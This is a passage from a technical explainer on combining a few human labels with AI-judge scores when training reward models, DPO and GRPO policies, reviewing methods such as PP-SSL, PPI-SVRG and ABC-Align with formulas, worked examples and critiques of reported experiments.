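The factor of 4 comes from a loose inequality in the proof. It matters when comparing PP-SSL with using human labels alone, which gives a variance of σ²/n. Even with unlimited AI scores, V is smaller than σ²/n only if σ_e² is less than a third of σ². For a single margin at zero, with evenly split preferences and an unbiased judge, this requires about 92% agreement. For most judges, then, the theorem shows that PP-SSL converges, but not that the AI scores speed it up.

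### What the PP-SSL experiments found

Shoham and colleagues tested PP-SSL with predictors that were accurate on one group of items and inaccurate on another. In a simulated regression with 20 true labels and about 1,000 predictions, PP-SSL had the lowest error when the predictor was badly biased and roughly matched the best fixed λ. On California house prices, with 102 labels, it did about as well as PPI++, which chooses one λ in advance. In estimating age from photographs, with 698 labels and a deep network, PP-SSL beat PPI++, while training on true and predicted labels pooled together did worse than training on the true labels alone.

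The largest gains came from classifying CIFAR-10 images. The researchers corrupted the pictures of cats, dogs and deer, and used a predictor trained on clean images. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all ten classes at the strongest corruption, with 4,500 true labels.

| Corruption | True labels only | Pooled | PPI++ | PP-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 82.9 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
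| Saturation | 80.7 | 80.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Shot noise | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Spatter | 66.1 | 66.1 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Speckle noise | 77.7 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 81.5 |

Noise reduction doesn't easily explain the spatter result. The model trained on true labels alone classified only about 14% of the corrupted animals correctly, close to the predictor's 13%, even though the model had roughly 1,350 labelled images from those classes. It had probably not finished learning. PP-SSL reached 58%, but a correction that averages zero and uses a predictor this poor shouldn't have made so large a difference.

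Frankel and colleagues tested PP-SSL on preference data. They trained the scoring layer of a three-billion-parameter reward model on human labels for 5% of the pairs, with smaller reward models as judges. Human labels alone gave 66% accuracy on held-out pairs. PP-SSL gave 72% with a judge that agreed with humans on 82% of pairs, 71% at 74% agreement and 70% at 66% agreement. With an untrained judge, which agreed on 50%, PP-SSL matched the accuracy of human labels alone, as expected if λ falls to zero.

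These gains also look too large to come from noise reduction alone. If preferences are evenly split, a judge that agrees with human labels 66% of the time has a ρ² of about 0.10 with them, so using it should reduce noise about as much as having 1.1 times as many human labels. Yet that judge added four points of accuracy, while raising the human-labelled share from 1% to 5% added only two.

In a test that used DPO to train all the parameters of a three-billion-parameter model, PP-SSL reached 69% with human labels for 5% of the pairs. Training on human labels alone reached 64% with the same 5% and 68% with 30%. The "AI" labels were copies of the human labels with 10% flipped at random. They reproduce each rater's personal choices, which a real AI judge can't see, so the covariance C doesn't disappear as the model learns. This makes the test more favourable to the correction than real AI feedback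 would be.

Online tuning had mixed results. In a separate reward-model test with 10% of labels flipped, a fixed λ of about 0.6 gave 67% accuracy, compared with 64% for PP-SSL's online rule.

### Using an old gradient as the control variate

Stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), which Johnson and Zhang published in 2013, reduces noise without any AI labels. It applies to training on a fixed dataset, where the noise comes from picking a few items at a time. At intervals, the developer saves a copy of the parameters, called a snapshot, and computes the gradient over the whole dataset at the snapshot. Each later step uses

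gradient(item, now) − gradient(item, snapshot) + full gradient(snapshot)

SVRG uses an item's gradient at the snapshot as a control variate with full weight. That gradient resembles the item's current gradient, and the developer knows its exact average over the dataset. As training settles and the parameters stay close to the snapshot, the first two terms nearly cancel and the noise fades. SVRG can therefore keep a constant step size and still converge to the minimum at an exponential rate, provided the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards enough in every direction).

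Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PPI-SVRG*, replace the snapshot's true labels with AI labels:

human gradient(item, now) − AI gradient(item, snapshot) + AI gradient(all N + n items, snapshot)

Here n and N count the items in the whole dataset. The full gradient now includes items that no human has labelled, so it is more precise. If the AI labels are perfect, the step has the same form as SVRG with every item labelled.

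The simplest application is estimating an average. With the loss (θ − Y)²/2, an item's gradient is θ − Y, and the PPI-SVRG gradient is

θ − [Y − F + F̄(all)]

The bracket's average over the labelled items is Ȳ(n) + F̄(all) − F̄(n), which is the PPI estimate with overlapping sets. PPI-SVRG therefore settles around this estimate, with some extra noise from the gradient steps.

Ao and colleagues nevertheless report large gains over PPI on the deforestation and galaxy data. With the fewest labels, the mean squared error was 52% lower for deforestation (16 labels) and 43% lower for galaxies (167 labels). According to the formula, such gains would be impossible if both methods used the same predictions and ran to convergence. The gains may come from stopping early, or from recalibrated predictions if PPI didn't also use them. PPI-SVRG's reported confidence intervals are also narrower, partly because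 the researchers multiplied its estimated standard error by 0.95.

For strongly convex losses, Ao and colleagues prove that the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches an error floor. The factor depends on the loss, the step size and the number of steps per round, but not on the AI labels. The floor is proportional to the variance in the human gradient that remains once the item and its AI label are known, so poor AI labels raise it. A smaller step size also lowers the floor.

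However, the theorem measures the loss on the human-labelled set, and ordinary SVRG on those labels would reach the minimum of that loss with no error floor, so the AI labels can only do harm by this measure. Any benefit from them would have to appear in the loss over all items, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proof also treats the step as unbiased for the gradient on the labelled set, although the two AI terms generally have different averages there. A second theorem, for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, accounts for that difference, but its proof assumes a key variance bound instead of deriving it.

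The neural-network test used 3,000 true labels and 27,000 further images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. PPI-SVRG raised test accuracy from 92.7% to 95.6% with the Adam optimiser, and from 92.1% to 94.8% with momentum. It did worse than ordinary training for roughly the first ten passes, while the parameters were changing quickly and the snapshot's gradients were poorly correlated with the current ones. Ao and colleagues reduced this problem by gradually raising the correction weight.

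The predictor in this test was 99% accurate, and the researchers had trained it on another 30,000 true labels. With AI labels that good, pooling them with the true ones might have worked as well or better, but the test doesn't include that comparison.

### Fresh labels and reused labels

The theory behind PP-SSL assumes that every step draws new human-labelled items from the whole population. In real training, developers collect one set of labels and pass through it repeatedly. Shoham and colleagues reused their 20 simulated labels for up to 3,000 passes and the 698 photograph labels for up to 100.

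With a fixed dataset, the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the corrected loss on that dataset. It is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss over all prompts, because the labelled set differs from the population by chance and every pass reuses the same set. For parameters chosen before the data is collected, this chance difference would average to zero over many newly collected datasets. After the first few steps this is no longer exactly true, because the parameters already depend on the labels.

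Suppose people are evenly split on some kind of pair, and a developer trains for 1,000 steps with 50 human labels per step. If every label were new, the 50,000 labels would estimate the split with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the developer instead reuses the same 500 labels 100 times, the standard error is 2.2 points, and further steps with those labels don't reduce it. A judge with 80% agreement, the best λ and unlimited AI scores would lower this error to 1.8 points.

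The variance floor therefore applies at two levels. Each step has a floor of S divided by the number of human labels in the batch, but this noise largely averages out over many steps. The dataset has a floor of S divided by the total number of human labels, which further steps can't reduce. SVRG reduces only the batch noise, while AI labels can also reduce the error of the dataset. A developer who wants both benefits could apply ordinary SVRG to the corrected loss.

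Reuse also complicates the choice of λ. If a batch holds 32 pairs of each type, the factor N/(N + n) is one half. If the full dataset has 500 human-labelled pairs and 50,000 others, the factor is 0.99. Setting λ to minimise batch noise therefore gives about half the weight that would minimise the dataset's error.

PP-SSL's rule has a further problem when labels are reused. The average gradient then depends on λ, so a shorter corrected gradient is not necessarily less noisy. If a flexible model memorises the human labels, their gradient is close to zero, and any correction makes the total gradient longer. The rule then lowers λ and turns off the AI labels just when the model is overfitting. This could be one reason the online rule did worse than a fixed λ in Frankel and colleagues' test.

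### The extra computation

The human and AI gradients on a labelled pair share J, so the model needs to process the pair only once to find its margin. Frankel and colleagues note that computing both gradients then takes one additional backward pass, which uses errors in the output to calculate slopes for the parameters. Their method uses the same three gradients as PP-SSL, and they count N + 2n examples per step for it, compared with N + n for pooling. With ten AI-only pairs for every human-labelled one, the count is 9% higher than for pooling.

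With a fixed λ, the developer can avoid this extra pass by combining the two slopes on each labelled pair into a single number, (p − Y) − λ·(p − F), and running one backward pass. Tuning λ requires separate gradients because the tuning rule uses their inner product. For a model with three billion parameters, storing one more gradient at two bytes per parameter takes about 6 gigabytes.

Most of the extra computation, compared with training on human labels alone, comes from processing the AI-only pairs. PPI-SVRG adds a pass over the entire dataset for every snapshot. In the MNIST test, each round of about 12 steps required gradients for 30,000 images at the snapshot and two more for each of the 3,000 labelled images, or 36,000 in total. Ordinary training required 3,000. Ao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps, so PPI-SVRG used about twelve times the computation to reach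 its higher accuracy.

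## When is it worth accepting some bias?

The variance floor limits only unbiased estimates. A developer can get below it by letting some of the judge's bias into the estimate. ABC-Align, the method that Frankel and colleagues propose for training with few human labels, is based on this idea. Accepting the bias is worthwhile when it is small compared with the noise in the corrected estimate, but a bias that small is hard to measure.

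### Two weights instead of one

In the corrected estimate, the human average always has full weight and the developer chooses only λ. ABC-Align uses two weights, a and b. For a win rate, it gives

estimate = a·Ȳ(n) + b·F̄(N) + (1 − a − b)·F̄(n)

In training, the human and AI gradients replace the averages. Setting a = 1 gives the corrected estimate, with b as λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 uses only the AI scores. Setting a = n/(N + n) and b = N/(N + n) pools all the labels.

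Let B be the judge's bias, meaning its average over the whole pool minus the human average. Both AI averages are off by B, and their weights add up to 1 − a, so the estimate has a bias of (1 − a)·B. The choice of b affects only the noise. The mean squared error is

(1 − a)²·B² + [a²·σ² + 2a(1 − a − b)·C + (1 − a − b)²·σ_f²]/n + b²·σ_f²/N

where σ² and σ_f² are the variances of the human and AI labels (or gradients) and C is their covariance. The first term is the squared bias, the second is noise from the labelled pairs, and the third is noise from the further pairs.

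With very many AI scores the third term disappears, and the best b for a given a is (1 − a) + a·C/σ_f². The estimate then simplifies to

a × (corrected estimate with the best λ) + (1 − a) × (AI average)

The corrected estimate has no bias and a variance of S/n, the variance floor. The AI average has a bias of B and almost no noise. Mixing them gives a mean squared error of (1 − a)²·B² + a²·S/n, which is lowest at

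a = B²/(B² + S/n)

At this weight the mean squared error is a·S/n, so it is always below the floor unless S is zero.

### What the exchange is worth

In the running example, with 200 human labels, S/n is 0.0008 and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.0283. The judge's bias is 0.08, so the best a is 0.89. This lowers the root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and noise, only slightly, from 0.0283 to 0.0267. If a different judge tracked the human labels equally well but was only two points too high, the best a would be 0.33 and the error would be 0.0163, lower than with either the corrected estimate (0.0283) or the AI average alone (0.02).

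The gain can also be expressed in labels. The corrected estimate would need n/a labels to reach a mean squared error of a·S/n, and n/a equals n + S/B². If the developer knows B, accepting the bias is therefore worth S/B² extra human labels, however many the developer already has. That is 25 labels for the judge with an eight-point bias and 400 for the judge with a two-point bias. An extra 400 labels would triple a set of 200 but add only 4% to a set of 10,000.

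With the better judge, 200 human labels would be as useful as 900 without any judge. The limits that Dorner and colleagues proved don't rule this out, because they apply only to unbiased estimators. Frankel and colleagues cite those limits as a reason to accept some bias.

### Measuring the bias

The formula for a requires B, which the developer must estimate from the same few human labels. The natural estimate is the AI average minus the corrected estimate. With 200 labels, this estimate's standard error is also 0.0283. If the measured bias is 0.02, the 95% interval for the true bias runs from about −0.035 to 0.075. The best a would be 0 if the true bias were 0, and 0.88 if it were 0.075.

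If the developer guesses the bias wrong and sets a to 0.33 for a judge whose bias is really 0.08, the error rises to 0.054, almost twice that of the corrected estimate. Collecting more labels makes the bias easier to measure but also reduces the gain from accepting some of it. Once the bias is twice its standard error, the best a is 0.8, and even a developer who knew B exactly could lower the error by only 11%. For the judge with a two-point bias, the bias reaches twice its standard error at 1,600 labels.

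Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, study this problem for companies that want to use old product experiments to make the estimate from a new one more precise. They prove that borrowing from a biased experiment always lowers the mean squared error if the bias and variances are known. If the biases have to be estimated, the weights given to the old experiments partly fit the noise in those estimates, and the result can be worse than not borrowing. One remedy they propose is to borrow only if a statistical test indicates that the bias is small.

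When estimating a single number, no combination of an unbiased estimate and a possibly biased one can beat the unbiased estimate at every possible bias, as *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) explains. The paper compares several rules for combining the two by plotting error against bias. Its own rule puts the squared measured bias into the formula for the best weight. In a simulation with two independent estimates of equal variance, this rule beat the unbiased estimate up to a bias of about two standard errors. Most of the rules did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias adds error but is still hard to detect.

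The table applies this rule to the running example, assuming unlimited AI scores, a normally distributed corrected estimate and a known S. The entries are root-mean-square errors.

| True bias of the judge | Corrected estimate (a = 1) | Best a, bias known | a set from the measured bias | AI average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0283 | 0 | 0.0193 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.0283 | 0.0163 | 0.0227 | 0.02 |
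| 0.04 | 0.0283 | 0.0231 | 0.0281 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.0283 | 0.0267 | 0.0316 | 0.08 |

When the developer has to measure the bias, accepting some bias helps only if the true bias is below about four points. The eight-point bias in the running example is close to the worst case, and there the rule raises the error by 12% instead of lowering it by 6%. A developer would need other evidence that the bias is small, such as a large set of human labels from a very similar earlier task.

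### A gradient has many components

Accepting some bias is easier to justify for gradients, because the impossibility result concerns a single number. For three or more numbers, some combinations of the biased and unbiased estimates have a lower total squared error than the unbiased estimate alone, whatever the true values are, at least when the noise is normal. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) describes earlier work on combining biased and unbiased estimates of K quantities. That work sets the strength of the adjustment to K − 2, which is positive only when K is at least three. With many components, the developer needs to know only the overall size of the bias, and the errors in measuring it partly average out.

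*Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) chooses its weight by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total error, and ABC-Align's tuning rule follows the same principle.

But one component can have a large error even when the total error is lower, as Oberst and colleagues note. Suppose a gradient has 100 components with equal noise, and the judge is biased in only one, which controls the preference for long answers. If that bias is five times the standard deviation of the noise, the best single a is 0.2. The total squared error then falls by 80%, but the squared error in the length component becomes 16 times as large. ABC-Align uses one a for all parameters, so it can reduce the total error and still strengthen a preference for long answers.

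### Tuning both weights during training

PP-SSL tunes λ to make the gradient shorter, which works because λ doesn't change the average gradient. The same rule would fail for *a*. If the model has already learned the judge's preference for long answers, the AI gradient averages zero, while the human gradient still pushes the model back towards shorter answers. The shortest combination leaves out the human labels, so the model would keep the judge's bias.

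Frankel and colleagues fix this by subtracting 2(1 − a)·H from the squared length, where H is the inner product of the true gradient and the bias of the AI gradient. On average, the result equals the step's mean squared error plus a constant that doesn't depend on a or b. The controller, the procedure that adjusts the weights, works as follows:

1. Start with a = 1 and b = 0, which uses human labels alone.
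2. Draw a batch of human-labelled pairs and a batch of AI-only pairs. Compute the three gradients, combine them with the current a and b, and update the model.
3. Split the human-labelled pairs into two halves. Estimate H as the inner product of the human gradient on one half and the AI gradient minus the human gradient on the other, then swap the halves and average. The two halves share no pairs, so their noise cancels on average.
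4. Change a and b slightly to reduce the adjusted squared length, keep a between 0 and 1, and use the new weights for the next batch.

Frankel and colleagues prove that the average error over T steps exceeds that of the best fixed pair of weights by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. Like the theory behind PP-SSL, the proof assumes new labels at every step. In their experiments, they smoothed the estimate of H over many batches to reduce its noise, which they acknowledge weakens the guarantee.

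### A simulated test

The first experiment used a reward that is a weighted sum of 20 features. The researchers generated 50 human-labelled pairs and 5,000 AI-labelled pairs, and biased the AI judge by adding a fixed error to its feature weights. They trained a linear reward model for 2,000 steps and repeated this 25 times at each of six levels of bias.

With an accurate judge, ABC-Align nearly matched training on AI labels alone and beat human labels alone, PP-SSL and the doubly robust weight. ABC-Align's accuracy fell gradually as the judge's bias grew. Most of the gain came on hard pairs, where the two responses had similar rewards. The learned a and b moved towards their theoretical best values during training.

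All the judges in this simulation were good, however. The vector of true weights typically has a length of about 4.5, and the added error has a length of at most 1, so even the most biased judge would rank about 93% of pairs correctly. Fifty labels are very few for learning 20 weights, so relying on such a judge is an easy choice. The test doesn't show what the controller does when the judge is badly wrong.

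### Reward models with flipped labels

For the main reward-model test, Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a three-billion-parameter model on roughly 78,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. They used the dataset's own labels as the human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs. They flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the remaining labels at random to imitate an AI judge.

ABC-Align was the most accurate method in all nine combinations. With 1% human labels and 20% flips, it ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. It also did best on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The version trained with 5% human labels and 10% flips scored 69.2%, compared with 67.0% for PP-SSL, 64.8% for pooling and 61.1% for human labels alone.

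Frankel and colleagues' flipped labels bias the loss, although the paper calls them unbiased because flips are equally likely in both directions. The flips move every preference towards a tie, as in Xia and colleagues' experiments. With 20% flips, the margin that fits a 90% preference drops from about 2.2 to 1.0, though no preference reverses. Held-out accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks first, so this kind of bias barely affects it. The test therefore favours methods that accept bias, and is weak evidence about a judge that prefers the wrong response on some kinds of pair.

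Pooling should also have done well under these conditions. On closely matched pairs, a label with a 20% chance of being flipped carries about 36% as much information as a clean one. The 77,000 noisy labels would be worth about 28,000 clean ones, far more than the 780 human labels. Yet pooling did no better than PP-SSL's 70%. With so few human labels, a method that relies on the AI labels should perform about as well as pooling, so ABC-Align's seven-point lead is hard to explain.

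Another test compared fixed weights, using 5% human labels and 10% flips. For ABC-Align, the researchers tried only combinations in which *a* and *b* add up to 1. These give no weight to the AI gradient on the labelled pairs, so they amount to pooling with an adjustable weight on the human labels and no control variate. The best of them, with *a* near 0.2, reached 69%, compared with 68% for the online controller and 67% for the best unbiased combination. In this test, a well-chosen pooling weight was therefore enough to match ABC-Align.

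These figures also don't fit the main results. This test had five times as many human labels as the hardest setting and half as many flips, yet ABC-Align's accuracy was nine points lower. Frankel and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Reward models with real judges

Frankel and colleagues also ran ABC-Align in their test with smaller reward models as judges, where human labels alone gave 66% accuracy. They say their main judge's disagreements were concentrated on features such as length and formatting, which makes this a better test of accepting bias than random flips. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

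| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 large | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

ABC-Align led by three to seven points. Its best result came with the second-best judge, but the gap between 78% and 76% may be due to chance, since sampling error from the 2,000 test pairs alone gives each figure a standard error of about one point.

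The last row is harder to explain. The untrained judge agreed with human labels no more often than chance, and pooling its labels with the human ones cut accuracy from 66% to 55%. The best weights for such a judge should be close to a = 1 and b = 0, which would give the same accuracy as human labels alone. PP-SSL did match that accuracy, but ABC-Align reached 71%. The extra five points can't have come from information about human preferences in the judge's labels.

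One possible explanation is that labels unrelated to human preferences pull the model's margins towards zero. In small amounts, they might limit overfitting to the few human labels, as an ordinary penalty on large weights would. Comparing ABC-Align with training on human labels with such a penalty would test this. Until that comparison is made, the gains in the other rows may also come partly from this effect. The researchers report no repeated training runs for this experiment, so it isn't clear how much the results vary.

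### Direct preference optimisation

ABC-Align also did best in the DPO test with 10% flipped labels. The test used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. With human labels for 5% of the pairs, ABC-Align ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for human labels alone.

Flipped labels also make a preference look weaker, even when its direction stays the same. This matters in DPO because the margin determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If 10% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference looks like 82% and the fitted margin shrinks by about 30%. Held-out ranking accuracy doesn't measure how this affects the text the model writes, and the experiment includes no comparison of generated responses.

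### Bias that remains as the data grow

Collecting more human labels reduces the noise but, for a fixed a, not the bias. With a = 0.33 and a judge that is two points too high, the estimate stays 1.3 points too high however many labels the developer collects, whereas with 2,000 labels the corrected estimate would have a standard error of only 0.9 points. A developer who keeps collecting labels therefore has to keep raising a.

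An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for bias, because it measures only the scatter. With 200 labels, a judge with a two-point bias and the best a, the usual 95% interval would contain the true win rate only about 71% of the time. If the judge's bias were really eight points and the developer used the same a, the interval would almost never contain the true rate. This is a strong reason to stay with the corrected estimate when reporting a win rate or choosing between two models.

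Training doesn't require a confidence interval for each gradient, but bias can build up over many steps. ABC-Align minimises the error of each step, so the n in its formula is the number of human labels in a batch. Batches are small and noisy, so minimising each step's error favours a biased gradient. If the running example's win rate is estimated by gradient steps with 16 human labels each, the best a for one step with the eight-point judge is 0.39, which leaves a bias of 4.9 points. The noise largely averages out over many steps, but the bias is in the same direction every time, so the estimate settles near 65% instead of 60%. For all 200 labels together, the best a is 0.89, which leaves a bias of only 0.9 points.

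*ABC-Align* proves that its method can beat PP-SSL using a fixed step size, for which the noise contributes as much to the bound at the end of training as at the start. The paper also gives a bound for step sizes that are smaller in longer runs. In that bound, the noise term shrinks as 1/√T but the squared bias stays, so for a long enough run the bound favours an unbiased gradient.

Frankel and colleagues propose a variant to remove this lasting bias. At each step, the developer updates a running average of the AI gradient minus the human gradient on the labelled pairs. This average tracks the judge's bias, and the developer subtracts (1 − a) times the average from the combined gradient. Because the average draws on many earlier batches, it is much less noisy than a measurement from one batch. The researchers prove that with suitable step sizes the average squared length of the true gradient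 shrinks as T^(−1/3), with no bias term left over, but they report no experiments with this variant. The proof doesn't cover reusing one labelled set. In that case, the running average also includes that set's chance errors.

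## How can it be used in reinforcement learning?

Reward modelling and DPO train on a fixed set of responses, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates new responses at every step, and a person, a judge or a program has to score them before the policy can learn from them. Here, Y and F are scores for a single response, such as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.

The developer wants to raise the policy's average score. Write u for the gradient of a response's log-probability, the direction in which the parameters must move to make that response more likely. The gradient of the average score, known as the policy gradient, is then

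average of Y·u over the policy's own responses

Responses with higher scores get more weight in the gradient estimate. Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It is unbiased but very noisy.

### Two sources of noise

Suppose the policy writes M responses, each to a different prompt, and humans score a random n of them. Even if humans scored all M, the gradient would depend on which responses the policy happened to write. Scoring only n of them adds a second source of noise, the choice of responses that humans see. If σ² is the variance of Y·u for one response, the total splits into

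σ²/n = σ²/M + σ²·(1/n − 1/M)

The first term comes from sampling the responses and the second from scoring only some of them.

Part of σ² comes from disagreement among raters. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates the variance of REINFORCE into the part that would remain with noise-free rewards and the part that annotation noise adds, and analyzes how much a developer should pay per score. If a score that costs c has noise variance proportional to c^(−p), then under a fixed budget the annotation-noise term is proportional to c^(1−p). Paying more per score reduces that term only if p is above 1. Averaging several raters gives p = 1 and leaves the term unchanged, so the money is better spent on more responses with one rater each, as it was for win rates.

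### A baseline and an AI judge together

The usual control variate in reinforcement learning is a baseline, a number b that developers subtract from the score Y, so that Y·u becomes (Y − b)·u. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, and u therefore averages zero over the policy's responses. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses this fact to show that any baseline depending only on the prompt leaves the exact gradient unchanged. Developers usually try to set b to the expected score on that prompt, which they estimate by training a second network, the critic, or by averaging the scores of several responses.

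The AI scores enter as a second control variate. If the judge scores all M responses, the estimator with both is

average over n of (Y − b)·u + λ·[average over M of (F − c)·u − average over n of (F − c)·u]

Here c is a baseline for the AI scores. If humans score a random subset, the bracket averages zero, and the variance is

σ²/M + (1/n − 1/M)·[σ² − 2λC + λ²σ_f²]

As before, σ_f² is the variance of the AI gradient and C is its covariance with the human gradient, now with both baselines subtracted. The first term doesn't contain λ, so AI scores can reduce only the noise from incomplete human scoring. The baseline lowers σ², which reduces the noise from sampling responses and some of the noise from incomplete scoring.

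For example, suppose one parameter controls whether the policy answers formally or informally, and both styles are equally likely, so u is +½ for a formal response and −½ for an informal one. Style has no effect on quality, so the true gradient is zero. Humans accept 60% of responses in either style, the judge accepts 68%, and they agree on 80%, as in the running example. The policy writes 1,000 responses, and humans score 100 of them.

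| Estimator | Standard error of the gradient |
|---|---|
| 100 human scores, no baseline | 0.039 |
| 100 human scores, baseline | 0.024 |
| 100 human and 1,000 AI scores, no baseline | 0.023 |
| 100 human and 1,000 AI scores, baselines | 0.020 |
| 1,000 human scores, baseline | 0.008 |

Without baselines, the squared correlation between the human and AI gradients is 0.71, which makes the judge look far more useful than it is. Most of that correlation arises because both scores are positive on average, and a baseline removes this shared part without a judge. With baselines of 0.60 and 0.68, the squared correlation is 0.33, the same as for the win rate. To find out what a judge would add, a developer should measure the correlation after subtracting the baselines.

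The AI score is a kind of baseline. In the estimator, each human-scored response contributes (Y − b − λ·(F − c))·u, so the developer subtracts a prediction that depends on the response as well as the prompt, which researchers call an action-dependent baseline. Unlike subtracting an ordinary baseline, subtracting this one changes the average gradient, so the estimator adds the subtracted part back using the average over all M responses.

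### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, has become a standard method for training reasoning models. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G responses. Each response's reward R then becomes an advantage:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces Y − b in the policy gradient. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic. Because that mean includes the response's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G for groups of G responses, or 7/8 for groups of eight, but doesn't change its direction.

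Frankel and colleagues point out that the simplest way to add AI scores to GRPO, mixing the rewards before normalising them, doesn't produce the corrected gradient. Prompts with human scores would get the reward Y − λF, and prompts with AI scores alone would get λF. The method fails because normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so it isn't linear.

For example, humans might score four responses 1, 1, 0, 0 while the judge scores them 1, 1, 1, 0, with λ = ½. The mixed rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.415. Dividing the rewards by this standard deviation gives each unit of the AI score a weight of −0.5/0.415 = −1.21. If the judge gives the same four scores on a prompt that no human has scored, the rewards λF have a standard deviation of 0.217, so the weight is 0.5/0.217 = 2.31. The human-scored prompt therefore subtracts only about half of what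 the AI-only prompt adds, and much of the judge's bias remains. λ also stops working as a correction weight, because it cancels out of the AI-only advantages.

### Normalising each source separately

Frankel and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sources apart until after the normalisation:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each of n prompts with trusted scores and N further prompts.
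2. On the n prompts, the trusted source and the judge score the same responses. On the N prompts, only the judge scores them.
3. The developer turns each source's scores into advantages separately, using that source's own group mean and standard deviation.
4. The three sets of advantages give three gradients, which the developer combines with the weights a and b. The gradient of the penalty on drift doesn't depend on the scores, so the developer adds it once, unweighted.

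The judge's advantages now have the same form on both sets of prompts, so their difference averages zero. Each sample is a whole prompt with its group of responses, so n and N count prompts. With a = 1, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient that GRPO would compute with trusted scores on every prompt, though the division means this isn't exactly the gradient of the average reward.

Both sources must score the same responses because the correction relies on their errors being correlated. If the judge scored a new group of responses to each of the n prompts, the two gradients would share the prompts but not the random variation from sampling responses, and their covariance C would be much smaller.

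Separate normalisation also has a problem, which is that it can magnify tiny differences between the judge's scores. When all eight responses to a prompt are correct, the trusted scores are equal and every trusted advantage is zero. The judge may still rate the responses between 0.90 and 0.91, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes these differences as large as those between right and wrong answers. A developer could avoid both problems by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage is then linear in the reward, so mixing before or after this step gives the same gradient.

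Training on several goals at once raises a related problem. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO normalises the summed rewards, so the advantages are ±0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Normalising each reward before summing gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. In tests on mathematics, separate normalisation raised accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation worked less well in a test on calling software tools, where the model's correctness improved but it failed to learn the required format. The rewards in these tests measured different goals, so the results don't show which choice is better when two sources score the same quality.

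The published code for Q-Prop, an older method that used an action-dependent baseline and was claimed to be unbiased, contained the same kind of mistake as mixing before normalising. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) showed that the code divided the score minus the baseline by its standard deviation in the batch but left the compensating term undivided, so the two no longer cancelled. When Tucker and colleagues divided both terms, Q-Prop did no better on simulated robots than TRPO, the standard method it had seemed to beat, which showed that its advantage had come from the bias.

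### A test on school mathematics

Frankel and colleagues tried ABC-Align with GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B, using grade-school mathematics problems and groups of eight responses. A program checked the answers to the trusted prompts, which made up 5%, 10% or 30% of the total, and a reward model scored the rest. On held-out problems, the model trained with ABC-Align had a first-attempt accuracy of 72.1% with 5% trusted prompts and 75.2% with 30%. PP-SSL, the unbiased method, scored 1.5 to 2 points lower at each fraction. Training on the trusted prompts alone and pooling both did worse than PP-SSL, so the plain control variate also seems to have helped.

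The gaps are small, and the paper doesn't give their uncertainty. If the held-out set were the standard one of 1,319 problems, each accuracy from a single run would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Averaging over several training runs and testing every method on the same problems should make the comparison more precise than that.

No human scored any of these responses. An answer check is consistent, so a good enough judge could predict it perfectly, which no judge can do with human scores. The check also takes almost no compute to run on every problem with a known answer, so the scarcity of trusted scores is artificial. The experiment shows that the estimator can run inside GRPO, but it provides little evidence about combining human and AI opinions of writing or advice.

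The researchers also had to change how they set the weights, and estimated them afresh at every step. The policy's responses change during training, so the best a and b may drift, and a controller that learns slowly from past batches could lag behind. They again split the trusted part of each batch into two halves, and used the difference between the halves' gradients to measure the noise. To estimate the judge's squared bias, they subtracted the AI gradient from the trusted gradient on each half and took the inner product of the two differences. They then put these estimates into the formulas for the best weights.

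These weights depend on the same batch as the gradients they multiply. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their error formula therefore doesn't describe the update they ran. The formula would apply again if the weights came from the previous batch, but they would then be one step out of date.

The bias estimate can also be negative, and the researchers then set it to zero. The formula gives a = 0, so the step ignores the trusted scores and uses only the AI scores on the further prompts. If the judge's true bias is small compared with the noise, this could happen in about half the steps.

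### Small gains from action-dependent baselines

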